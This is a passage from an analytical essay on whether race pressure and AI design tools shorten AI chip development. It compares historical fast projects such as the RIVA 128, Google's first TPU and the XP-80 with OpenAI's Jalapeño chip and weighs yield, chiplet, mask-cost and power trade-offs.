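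Most of the time Nvidia saved was in the period after tape-out. It did its software work and fault-finding earlier, when engineers could still change the design cheaply, and so avoided a second fabrication run. The emulator raised design productivity only by letting engineers test a chip before it was made. Sequoia Capital credits the same method with letting Nvidia release new chips more than twice as often as its competitors.

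The account's obvious weakness is that nearly all of it comes from Huang and an investor, speaking more than 25 years later about a success. Nvidia's earlier failure with a different approach is a useful comparison, though. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia Co-founders Remember Their Startup Roller Coaster Ride*, Huang recalls that 90% of the NV1 did not work when it came back from the fab, and that Nvidia showed the same demonstration at a trade fair two years in a row.

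### Google's first TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, is the closest of these cases to a modern AI chip, and its designers published what they left out. In 2013 Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. Google responded with an urgent project to build its own chip for inference, which means running models that are already trained. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. The 15 months include the time after the team sent the design to be manufactured, so the design itself took less.

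The team first narrowed the chip's job by leaving training to graphics chips (GPUs), which Google went on buying. This let the TPU do its arithmetic mainly with 8-bit whole numbers, which need much smaller circuits than the usual floating-point numbers. The TPU had a grid of 65,536 identical multipliers at its centre. The control logic, which is the part that makes ordinary processors so difficult to design, took up 2% of the chip's area.

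Jouppi and colleagues name several choices that they made because of the schedule:

- They put the chip on a plug-in card that fits into existing servers, to reduce the risk of delay, although the connection was relatively slow.
- They had the server send each instruction to the chip, which made the hardware easier to design and debug.
- They left out circuits that save work when many of the numbers are zero.
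- They omitted many energy-saving features. At a tenth of its full load on one test program, the TPU used 88% of its full power. An Intel server processor used 56%.

"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" also estimates how much faster the TPU would have been with more design time. Four of the six main applications spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, because the TPU's memory was slower than that of the Nvidia K80, the GPU used for comparison. With the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have run the actual mix of work about 3.2 times as fast, or 1.9 times as fast if each application is weighted equally. Both figures include the time the chip spends communicating with its server. More careful circuit design might have raised the clock speed by half, but would have improved performance very little without the faster memory.

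On paper, Google gave up a lot of performance by hurrying. Suppose the better memory connection would have taken six more months, which is a guess, since Jouppi and colleagues give no figure. If the chip's value were proportional to its speed, a 3.2-fold improvement would justify the delay unless that value was halving faster than about every three and a half months, and few companies face that much time pressure. Google's choice makes more sense given its fixed target of ten times better cost-performance than a GPU. A server with TPUs delivered 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of one with K80 GPUs, even counting the power of the host processors. With power as a rough stand-in for cost, the team had passed its target without the faster memory.

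The estimate was also made with hindsight. Jouppi and colleagues measured the workload that existed after the chip was running, and they were surprised by how strictly application developers limited response times. Without that knowledge, a longer project might have used its extra months on the wrong improvement.

Google used a 28-nanometre process when the Intel processor in the same comparison used a 22-nanometre one. This is weaker evidence of haste than it may seem, because the K80, the most relevant competing chip, also used 28 nanometres. The team also turned down a faster route. It had started with FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, which would have avoided the wait for a fab. It dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs, so the project kept a minimum standard despite its urgency.

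### Lockheed's XP-80

During the Second World War, Germany was developing jets, and the US Army Air Forces wanted one quickly. The aircraft maker Lockheed built the XP-80, the prototype of America's first jet fighter to enter regular service. By Lockheed's count, a small team under the engineer Kelly Johnson finished it in 143 days in 1943. The team was this fast partly because it designed the airframe around an existing British engine.

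The aircraft first flew in January 1944. But the Air Forces wanted a more powerful American engine in the production version, so Lockheed had to enlarge the aircraft and redesign it around that engine. The fighter, by then called the P-80, reached service too late to fight in the war. The 143 days are therefore closer to the time a chip team takes to produce a working first version than to time-to-capability, which here would be the time until the military had a useful fleet.

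### When rivalry protected performance

Cold War weapons programmes faced a rival whose progress mattered a great deal, but on average they did not turn out like the XP-80. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, compared the results of twelve American programmes with the original predictions. Development took about a third longer than predicted and cost about three times as much. Performance usually came close to the prediction or exceeded it. When they could not meet every target, the armed services and their contractors mostly let costs rise and, to a lesser extent, let schedules slip.

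A simple account of racing predicts the opposite. One explanation is that a fighter or missile clearly worse than the enemy's may be worth very little, so the required quality rises with the rival's. A race can then make a project more ambitious as well as more urgent. Another is that contractors won work by promising a lot, so the predictions were too optimistic from the start. If so, a programme that finished a third late may still have been quick by peacetime standards. The figures show which promises people kept, but not how long the same weapons would have taken without a Soviet rival.

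Scherer's later paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), argues that a project can finish sooner without giving up quality, but that its cost rises more and more steeply as the schedule shrinks. A manager can add people, who get in each other's way. She can start later stages before the earlier ones are finished, and then redo some of the work. Or she can try several approaches at once and discard all but one.

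Trying designs in parallel saves time but takes more work. Suppose two designs each have an even chance of working and each takes six months to try. Trying the second only if the first fails takes an average of nine months and one and a half projects' worth of work. Trying both at once takes six months and two projects' worth. The chance that at least one works is 75% either way. If AI made design work much cheaper, the extra work would hardly matter, and a chip developer could hurry without the loss of quality that Hill and Stein found among biologists. This is an inference, and it covers only the design work, because trying two designs in silicon still means paying for two sets of masks.

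### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember the RIVA 128, the TPU and the XP-80 as fast projects because they worked. If the RIVA 128 had come back from the fab with a serious fault, Nvidia would have run out of money and few people would now discuss its emulator. Nobody has listed all the chip projects that gambled on a single tape-out, so we don't know how often the gamble fails. Hill and Stein's data avoid much of this problem because the archive includes the losers of races that ran to the end and many mediocre structures. The effects they found are also much smaller than the famous projects suggest. Observed projects got 11 to 20% shorter, and projects in the hypothetical survey got about a third shorter.

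The targets also mattered. Johnson's team had to build one flyable aircraft around an engine someone else had made, and Google's had to beat a GPU at a single kind of work by a stated margin. Under the fixed-target result described earlier, extra productivity turns into speed in cases like these. The RIVA 128 fits less well, because Nvidia wanted the fastest chip it could build and treated the date as fixed. Like the Cold War programmes, Nvidia protected performance, but it could not let the schedule slip, so it used its one new tool to eliminate the second tape-out.

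## What are AI chip makers doing with their design gains now?

The best-documented recent project is Jalapeño, the first chip that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has designed for its own data centres. Like Google's first TPU, it handles only inference. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into chips that can be manufactured, and Celestica, which worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI's engineers used the company's own AI models, and most of its rivals already have their own chips or are developing them. Jalapeño is therefore one of the first places to look for evidence that AI tools and race pressure together make projects faster.

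### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) presented the chip in June 2026 and reported that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out. It believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced, high-performance custom chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

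Both counts can be right, because they start at different points. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers a talk that OpenAI's engineers gave at an industry conference that August. In their account, the nine months ran from the first RTL description of the circuit to tape-out. The engineers had already settled on an architecture concept in late 2024.

Two of the dates in the table are inferences. The date for the first RTL, about February 2025, comes from counting back nine months from tape-out. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had been using working chips for three months, so the first ones probably arrived around May.

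| Step | Date | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | −16 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | about −12 |
| First RTL | About February 2025 | −9 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 0 |
| First chips in the lab | About May 2026 | +6 |
| First published results | August 2026 | +9 |
| Planned first deployment | By the end of 2026 | +13 |
| Most of the planned volume | Late 2027 | about +24 |

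A second nine-month period, from tape-out to the first results, is easy to confuse with the first. Shan and colleagues describe those results as coming "9 months into the program", meaning nine months after tape-out. In its own summary of its June announcement, OpenAI also describes the chip as going "from design to production" in nine months, although production in quantity was still more than a year away.

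Design time here includes architecture, so OpenAI's chip took about a year counted from the concept, or 16 months counted from the first hiring. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* puts the usual design time for a custom chip at a year and a half to two years. On those numbers, OpenAI saved between two months and a year. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, credits OpenAI with cutting typical timelines in half, which is right only if the typical figure also leaves out architecture work. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, uses the 16-month count and still calls it unusually fast for a company's first chip.

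### A full-sized chip

OpenAI reached this speed with a large chip. Jalapeño's main die is reticle-sized, as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes it on N3P, one of its 3-nanometre processes. Nvidia uses the same process for Rubin, its newest generation of AI chips, and a Rubin compute die is about the same size.

Jalapeño also uses HBM4, the latest generation of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. According to Shan and colleagues, only Nvidia and AMD adopted it sooner, and Google's and Amazon's long-established chip programmes had not yet done so. The memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second, more than any accelerator then shipping with the previous generation of the memory. The first TPU's designers, by contrast, accepted slow memory. OpenAI also designed the surrounding system, which has 128 chips to a rack and a network that joins up to 2,048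 chips.

The revised version of Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 17.5 quadrillion for one of Nvidia's Rubin dies. But it is rated at 700 watts, while a Rubin die draws between 900 and 1,150. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per watt as a Rubin die at its most efficient setting, and more than one at full power. OpenAI aimed for work per watt because its data centres are short of power.

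*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) compares OpenAI's chip with systems built on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, on three openly available language models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput and answered requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Shan and colleagues watched some of these tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests left out the long, many-step conversations that put the most load on a real service. They also think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin instead, because the two will work alongside each other. In their own comparison with Rubin's results from July, Jalapeño produces more text per megawatt and about the same amount per dollar.

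Those results are well above the minimum quality that makes a chip worth building. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips are generally not competitive. For OpenAI the minimum was high and rising, because Nvidia would be selling a new generation by the time Jalapeño was ready. A less refined chip six months earlier would have had to beat Blackwell by enough to justify a new software system, and then compete with Rubin almost immediately.

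#### What the AI models changed in the circuits

AI's part in the design is described most clearly for the arithmetic circuits. An AI chip does most of its calculation in matrix engines, which are large grids of multipliers and adders. Vector units do the remaining arithmetic on lists of numbers. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance made the matrix engines 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller, and that the new blocks also had better timing and power.

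OpenAI gave more detail in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news summary of what OpenAI published, engineers began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder saved about 15% of the area with no change in speed. OpenAI now put the total saving at about 13% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix engines, and said tests on the finished silicon had confirmed the improvements. The 13% covers only standard cells, the ready-made gates from which software assembles a circuit. The earlier 8% may describe the whole unit, including parts the models did not change, or OpenAI may have revised its estimate.

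OpenAI says the savings from a smaller matrix engine let the team "fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule". It could instead have made a smaller die, which is cheaper and has fewer defects, or stopped improving the circuits earlier and taped out sooner. An engine that is 10% smaller leaves room for 11% more engines in the same space. This matters more than usual here because a reticle-sized die can't grow, so the only way to add computing power is to shrink what is already on it.

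ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI also made major changes to the design up to the day of the RTL freeze, when engineers stop altering the circuit description so that layout can finish. OpenAI's engineers presented this as a deliberate method. They repeatedly measured the design on simulated work, changed it and verified it again, rather than writing a complete specification first.

A team that works this way treats its date as fixed and uses its faster tools to fit in more improvements before then. Nvidia did the same with the RIVA 128, and the approach matches the industry's older pattern of using productivity gains to expand a project's scope. But AI may also have made the date earlier. All About Circuits quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling CNBC that the company was surprised by how much the models shortened the timeline. If so, the schedule ended up shorter than planned, and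 OpenAI used part of its gain to finish sooner and part to improve the chip.

### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI credits close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's skill at implementation, and its own models, which it says accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Shan and colleagues mention money, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

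Broadcom's contribution to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was probably large. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI does the core design and Broadcom contributes specific knowledge. Implementation, which turns a circuit description into a layout that a fab can print, takes up much of the time between first RTL and tape-out. The chips also communicate through Broadcom's existing Tomahawk switches, so nobody had to design that part from scratch. Tom's Hardware suggests that Broadcom may also have saved time by reusing logic it already had. Reuse also produced the largest productivity gains of the 1990s and 2000s, long before anyone used language models for chip design.

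The pragmatic decisions are easier to see in the architecture:

- Jalapeño does not train models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers.
- One kind of chip does the whole inference job. Some firms use separate groups of chips to read a prompt and to write the answer, which can be more efficient but would have meant more hardware to design or manage.
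- The matrix engine has the same basic arrangement as the one in Google's TPUs.
- OpenAI had no earlier chip, so it did not need to support old software.
- The on-chip network and memory system are simpler than Nvidia's or Google's.

Another choice moved work from hardware to software. Jalapeño gives the programmer direct control over where data sits and how it moves between the chip's cores. Writing efficient programs for such a machine is tedious, so chip makers usually add hardware or elaborate software tools to spare people the effort. OpenAI instead expected AI to write the programs. It presents the choice as a way to get more performance, but the choice probably also saved design time, since engineers can fix a program in an afternoon, while fixing a circuit takes another run through the fab. The hardware is still complex in some ways, though. Jalapeño's cores fetch data ahead of time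 and can carry out instructions out of order, which most AI accelerators avoid.

Nobody has published how many months each cause saved. Money alone can't explain the time saved, because Meta and Microsoft are rich too and have worked on their own chips for much longer, yet Shan and colleagues judge that those programmes have not got off the ground. But that comparison doesn't show that AI made the difference, since the firms also differ in their teams, partners and aims.

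Shan and colleagues write that the short timeline shows that AI really is accelerating chip design, but then say that OpenAI's money, decisions and team make the speed "no surprise". The second claim weakens the first, because the timeline is weak evidence about AI if an excellent team with plenty of money and an experienced partner would have been about this fast anyway. The area savings are better evidence, because OpenAI compared the new circuits with ones that people had designed. They are evidence of a better chip, though, and only indirectly of a faster project. OpenAI also has an interest in crediting AI, because it sells the models involved.

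OpenAI designed Jalapeño between early and late 2025, at first with a model released in 2024. If weak models sped up that work significantly, the stronger models of 2026 should speed up the next chip more. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its second generation was "deep in development" and that a third was taking shape. The second chip's time from first RTL to tape-out would be a much better test of what AI contributes than Jalapeño alone, provided the chip is a similar size and OpenAI works with the same partner.

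### After tape-out

Jalapeño's first version, A0, seems to have worked well. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that samples were running AI models in the lab at the speed and power planned for production. According to ServeTheHome's notes on the conference talk, the first of these models, OpenAI's coding model Codex, ran in early 2026, but the chips arrived around May. The notes are a live transcript, and the author asks readers to excuse errors.

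AI may have saved more time on the chip's software than it did before tape-out. A new chip can't run a language model until someone writes kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that carry out the model's calculations. OpenAI started with no kernels. Using Codex and its newer GPT-Astra model, the team had three openly available models running at high performance within two months, although none was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by OpenAI's experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks.

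They compare this with Rubin, whose packaged design taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's. At the end of August 2026, the only Rubin results they could find came from early samples at CoreWeave, a cloud company. They conclude that OpenAI's software progressed faster than Nvidia's, though they can only infer this from what each company chose to publish.

Nvidia was well ahead in getting chips to users. In August, about ten months after tape-out, it was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. OpenAI was working through production qualification and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to collect reliability data with its data centre partners through January. They expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. They give the next goal as 100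 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, which would take around 80,000 chips, since a pair of racks holds 128 chips and draws about 160 kilowatts.

The whole programme will therefore take more than three years from the first hiring to reach capability, and the nine months reported in headlines are less than a quarter of that time.

#### The second version

OpenAI also kept improving the design after tape-out, and by August 2026 a revised version, B0, was already in the fab. Shan and colleagues report that B0 delivers about 25% more performance per watt than A0. It also has much better tracing (built-in recording of what the chip is doing), which they think probably draws on experience with the A0 chips.

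The earlier illustration can help judge whether OpenAI was right to make A0. If B0 is eight months behind A0, which is a guess, and performance per watt is the measure of a chip's value, then skipping A0 to wait for a chip that is 25% better would be worthwhile only if a chip's value halved more slowly than about every 25 months. That is about the rate for the patient developer in the earlier table. A developer in more of a hurry would do better to make A0 first. Without A0, OpenAI would also have known less about what to improve.

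OpenAI hardly had to choose between speed and quality. If B0 takes about as long to return from the fab as A0 did, it will be back early in 2027, well before the planned volume production. The software team can start work on the A0 chips, and the later chips can do most of the serving. A developer can hurry its first version with little loss of quality if production builds up slowly enough to leave time for a better second version and the developer can pay for two sets of masks.

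### AMD's gains went into better circuits

OpenAI then applied the same methods to another company's chip design. In November 2026 it described a collaboration with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, on important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. The models rewrote the RTL of circuits that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. According to 凤凰网, the best results improved PPA by 14%. For blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the improvements were in single-digit percentages.

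OpenAI describes this as a year's worth of design progress in less than five months. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, repeats the comparison but qualifies it with "allegedly". Taken literally, the comparison means the models worked about two and a half times as fast as AMD's usual process. But the 14% gain is only for the best blocks, and the gain for the whole GPU also depends on its memory, its wiring and the blocks the models did not work on.

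The comparison doesn't show that AMD taped out earlier. A team that makes a year's progress in five months could stop there and tape out seven months early. AMD instead put some of the improved blocks into designs that it recently sent for manufacture, and added others to its production files for future versions. Apparently only the first group was ready in time, and AMD neither delayed the chip for the second group nor moved it up because of the first. This is the clearest recent example of a company using a design gain to improve power, performance and area (PPA) while keeping the same date, although AMD has not explained how it chose the date.

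AMD had good reasons for this, because optimising blocks inside an existing design barely shortens the slowest tasks. Engineers still have to check the whole chip, lay it out and plan its packaging, and they also have to verify each rewritten block. This kind of tool raises the quality a team can reach in a given time but does little to reduce the minimum length of a project.

OpenAI's November publication also describes models designing a processor core from a written specification, a task closer to the start of a chip project. The core follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. A model that could do this for a large chip would shorten the work between architecture and verification, where saving time is at least possible. But a RISC-V core can be thousands of times smaller than an AI accelerator, and it has a mature standard to follow, whereas accelerator designers spend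 much of their effort deciding what to build.

### Do rivals finish sooner, or only release more often?

Nvidia used to introduce a new generation of data centre GPUs about every two years. At a trade fair in June 2024, Jensen Huang announced that the company would introduce one every year, and named Rubin as the generation for 2026. Rubin taped out in October 2025, 16 months after the announcement.

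Work on Rubin must have begun before its announcement, so the design took more than 16 months, and probably much longer. For the same reason, at least 26 months passed between the start of the project and the first shipments in August 2026. To release a product every year at that pace, Nvidia must have at least two projects under way at any time, and often three. Some releases are also not new designs. Blackwell Ultra, which came between Blackwell and Rubin, keeps the Blackwell architecture and adds memory. Nvidia has therefore shortened the time between releases by overlapping projects and alternating large changes with small ones. Nothing in these dates suggests that a full design takes less time than before.

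Nvidia has also kept raising its targets for each chip generation, rather than taking smaller steps, while under the strongest commercial pressure in its history. According to Shan and colleagues, a rack of Rubin chips delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the first Blackwell rack did at a similar stage of software development.

AMD's chip generations overlap too. StorageNewsletter reports that OpenAI's advice about where AI models were heading shaped AMD's MI400 accelerators and now extends to their successor, the MI500. OpenAI expected to begin using Helios, AMD's rack-scale system, in the second half of 2026, so AMD was already taking advice on the next generation before its customers had the current one in quantity. AMD has also moved from occasional to yearly releases, but without start dates for its chips, it is impossible to tell from the releases whether any single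 project became shorter.

Release dates can be a misleading guide to how long a chip takes to make. Meta announced the first version of MTIA, a chip it designs for its own services, in May 2023 and the second in April 2024, 11 months later. But it had designed the first version in 2020, about three years before announcing it.

OpenAI is now overlapping chip generations as its rivals do, with three in progress before the first has entered service. Its first chip was the exception, partly because of OpenAI's position. In the replacement model described earlier, a firm with a good product already on sale should take longer over the next one. Nvidia and AMD have such products and OpenAI had none, although it could buy theirs. Once Jalapeño is in service, OpenAI will have less reason to hurry any single successor and more reason to overlap them.

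The number of competitors is still growing. Google has TPUs for training and inference, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into designing chips. In the race models, each new rival raises the chance that someone else finishes first, which should shorten projects. But most of these companies build chips mainly for themselves, and they also buy from Nvidia. A rival's new chip lowers the rival's costs without making other companies' chips worthless, so the pressure to finish first is closer to the mild case, in which the runner-up keeps much of the value.

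Manufacturing may also have set some of these dates. Jalapeño and Rubin taped out within a month of each other, on the same TSMC process and with the same new generation of memory, HBM4, though Rubin's team had years of experience and Jalapeño's had never made a chip. This could be a coincidence, but a company that wanted HBM4 could not ship a chip much before memory makers could supply it in quantity. If it had finished its design six months sooner, it would have had to wait or settle for the older memory. OpenAI's architects designed Jalapeño to get the most out of its memory, so they had little reason to finish before HBM4 was ready.

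## Would a developer in a hurry build a smaller, simpler chip?

A developer in a hurry has good reason to simplify its chip, but weaker reasons to shrink it. A die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip, can cover a large area without being complex, because its complexity depends on how many different circuits engineers have to design and check. OpenAI designed Jalapeño quickly even though its main die fills the largest area a lithography machine can print, which suggests that a race need not produce small chips.

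### Fewer different circuits

*Design Conductor* (2026) puts the cost of a new leading-edge chip at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Verification often takes more than half of the spending, and it grows quickly with the number of different blocks because engineers also have to check how the blocks work together. Going from 10 blocks to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

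Copying a circuit takes much less work than designing a new one. *ZettaLith* (2025) proposes an AI inference machine in which engineers perfect one processing element of a few hundred transistors and repeat it across the die. It claims that this makes verification simpler by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has built the machine, but Google's first TPU used the same idea in its grid of identical multipliers.

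A hurried team could instead keep the complex design and check it less thoroughly. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026), which reviews the errors found in a sensor chip for a particle detector at CERN, warns that shortcuts let faults go undetected and lead to expensive redesign late in the project. MOSAIX's engineers saved time by reusing tests written for one block on the larger units containing it, but the simulations still took the equivalent of about 200 days with 64 running at once.

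Better tools weaken this case for simplicity. Suppose a complex chip takes 12 months to design and a simple one takes six. If AI makes all the work ten times faster, choosing the simple chip saves less than three weeks instead of half a year. But tools rarely speed up every stage equally. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that the speedups that design software companies advertise, such as Synopsys's "up to 50×", apply to selected activities. If verification takes 40% of a project and becomes 50 times faster, the project gets only 39% shorter, or less if checking the AI's work adds time. A simpler chip also shortens the stages that the tools barely speed up.

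### Smaller dies and reused parts

Small dies have a separate advantage, which comes from the fab. Every wafer has some defects, and a large die is more likely to catch one. Yield is the share of dies that work. *Floorplet* (2023) gives the terms of a widely used formula for it, the negative binomial model, in which A is the die's area, D is the number of defects per unit of area, and α describes how much the defects cluster:

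yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses 0.13 defects per square centimetre for a 7-nanometre process early in its life. At that density, and assuming α is 3, an 800 mm² die, close to the maximum size, has A × D = 1.04 and a yield of 41%. A 100 mm² die has a yield of 88%. The fab therefore has to process more than twice as much silicon to get the same working area from the large dies. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers this formula to the simpler Poisson model, which ignores clustering and would put the large die's yield at 35%.

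A new process usually has more defects than a mature one, so the advantage of small dies is greatest on the newest processes. For 3 nanometres, *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating chip costs, assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre. With that density, the formula above gives yields of 8% for the large die and 63% for the small one. Real yields should be higher, because many defects land where they do no harm.

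Higher yield gives a hurried developer more working chips from the first wafers. But a large chip can avoid much of the yield penalty if its design is repetitive. A chip with many identical cores can switch off a broken one and use the rest, whereas the formula counts any chip with a defect as lost. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do this with both its cores and its memory channels.

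A developer can also get small dies by splitting a large chip into chiplets, which a manufacturer joins in one package. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates that defects cause more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip at 5 nanometres, and that splitting can save up to half the cost of the dies. The first splits save the most, and going from three chiplets to five reduces the cost of defects by less than another 10%. Joining the chiplets can also fail, and a bad joint wastes good dies. For a 900 mm² chip at 7 nanometres, one common type of packaging costs about as much as the silicon.

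Chiplets probably save more time through reuse. A chiplet that already works in another product needs no new design and much less checking. It can also stay on an older process. *ZettaLith* proposes keeping memory, external links and analogue circuits off the newest process, because these parts usually need several attempts on each new process and often delay the whole product. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale by putting Jalapeño's links to other chips on a separate chiplet, which TSMC makes on a different 3-nanometre process.

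However, each different die needs its own masks. *Mozart* (2025) calculates the cost of each chip as its manufacturing cost plus the one-time costs divided by the number of chips. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) puts a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process at over $30 million. That would be about $375 a chip if spread over the 80,000 or so chips in 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, but $30,000 a chip if spread over 1,000. *CATCH* accordingly finds that small chiplets are a poor choice at low volume unless several products can use them.

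The same calculation applies to a developer that ships a rough first version and improves it later, since a full revision also needs new masks. The cost would be minor for a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips. The first version also speeds up the second. The MOSAIX team taped out a prototype in August 2025, received it six months later, and credits the groundwork for it with shortening the design of the final chip.

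Using an older manufacturing process would also save design work. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that each new process adds design rules and restrictions, which raise the cost of designing for it. But time pressure has not made AI chips smaller so far. They report that design teams are trying to cut validation from years to months, while the silicon area in each package keeps growing.

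### Changing only the wiring

The fastest way to make a new chip is to change almost nothing about the last one. Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, does this with chips that can each run only one AI model. An ordinary AI chip loads a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Taalas builds the weights into the chip as read-only memory, which the fab fixes during manufacture. In *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (The Next Platform, 2026), co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and also multiply by it.

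Engineers put a new model on a Taalas chip by redesigning only two of its roughly 100 layers, both of them metal wiring. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* compares this with the six months it would otherwise take.

The two-month figure is Taalas's own, and Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* warns that it still needs confirmation in production. At least the design step seems possible to automate. *Ankhdjet* (2026) describes an open-source compiler that turns a model's weights into a mask-ready layout for a much older process, although the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1.

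Two months is also only the time for a new version. Taalas spent about two and a half years getting to its first product, the HC1, and laid out much of it by hand. A developer that wanted such a short cycle during a takeoff would have to start that initial work well beforehand.

The HC1 is simple in many ways. It needs no stacked memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling, and TSMC makes it on an older 6-nanometre process. Taalas built it with 24 people and $30 million. But it holds the 8 billion weights of the model Llama 3.1 8B, which take up so much space that the chip, at 815 mm², is nearly as large as a chip can be. Taalas claims it produces 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative.

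Larger models need many chips. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, work out on paper how to build a model with 120 billion weights into chips. The obvious approach would need over 200 different sets of masks, costing at least $6 billion. Their design stores the weights in the pattern of the upper wiring, which lets the model fit on 16 chips that share 60 of their 70 mask layers. They estimate one-time costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later update of the weights.

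#### What a fixed model gives up

A chip with built-in weights becomes obsolete when its owner wants a better model. The Next Web notes that new models now arrive almost monthly. The HC1 accepts small fine-tuning adjustments, but its model dates from 2024. Taalas also compressed the weights to three and six bits, which made the answers somewhat worse.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, over three years, their design would do 12.65 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of Nvidia H100 GPUs if the model never changed, and 8.57 times as much if the weights changed every year. If the second figure includes two updates and each further update costs the same, releasing a new model every two months would shrink the advantage to about 2.5 times. The H100 came out in 2022, so a design with that advantage might not beat the latest GPUs.

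Google has reportedly made this choice already. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, first proposed a chip with the weights of the Gemini model built in, but Google rejected the idea because the chip would have become outdated too quickly. Frozen v2 would instead fix parts of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and load new weights from memory. According to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*, employees expect it to serve six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPUs. Google hopes to deploy it from 2028.

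Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, make the same compromise for much smaller models. Their company, Exstill, has designed but not yet manufactured a 575 mm² chip with a fixed architecture, on which a new task needs "a training run rather than a new chip". The model has 1.7 billion weights and would mostly assist a larger one, for example by drafting text that the larger model checks. In their simulations, this lets large open models answer a single user up to 6.6 times as fast. A developer in a hurry could use fixed chips for such helper models while its main model kept changing.

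The argument for building models into silicon depends on the main models changing more slowly than they do now, but in a takeoff they would presumably change faster. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* predicts that language models will improve more slowly, which would give chip designers a known target. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to combine its technology for building models into chips with AMD's GPUs, which can run any model (AMD, 2026). The purchase fits a bet that some models will stay in use for a long time, but it is little evidence about a race in which a model a few months old is worth much less.

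### When electrical power is scarce

The case against a quick, rough chip is strongest when something other than design time limits how much computing a developer can do. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is limited by electrical power for data centres, not by money or floor space. A company can order more chips much faster than it can get a larger grid connection, more cooling and backup power. Some companies install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid. Jensen Huang made the same point at a trade fair in 2026: "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue."

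The usual measure is tokens per second per megawatt, or tokens per unit of energy. When power is limited, a weak chip takes up power that a better chip could have used. A chip from an older process usually needs more energy for the same calculation. Splitting a large model across small dies can also waste power, because moving data between them takes energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured a current Nvidia GPU, the B300, running a small model for one to 16 users. More than 99.7% of its energy went to things other than arithmetic, mainly moving data and running layers of software.

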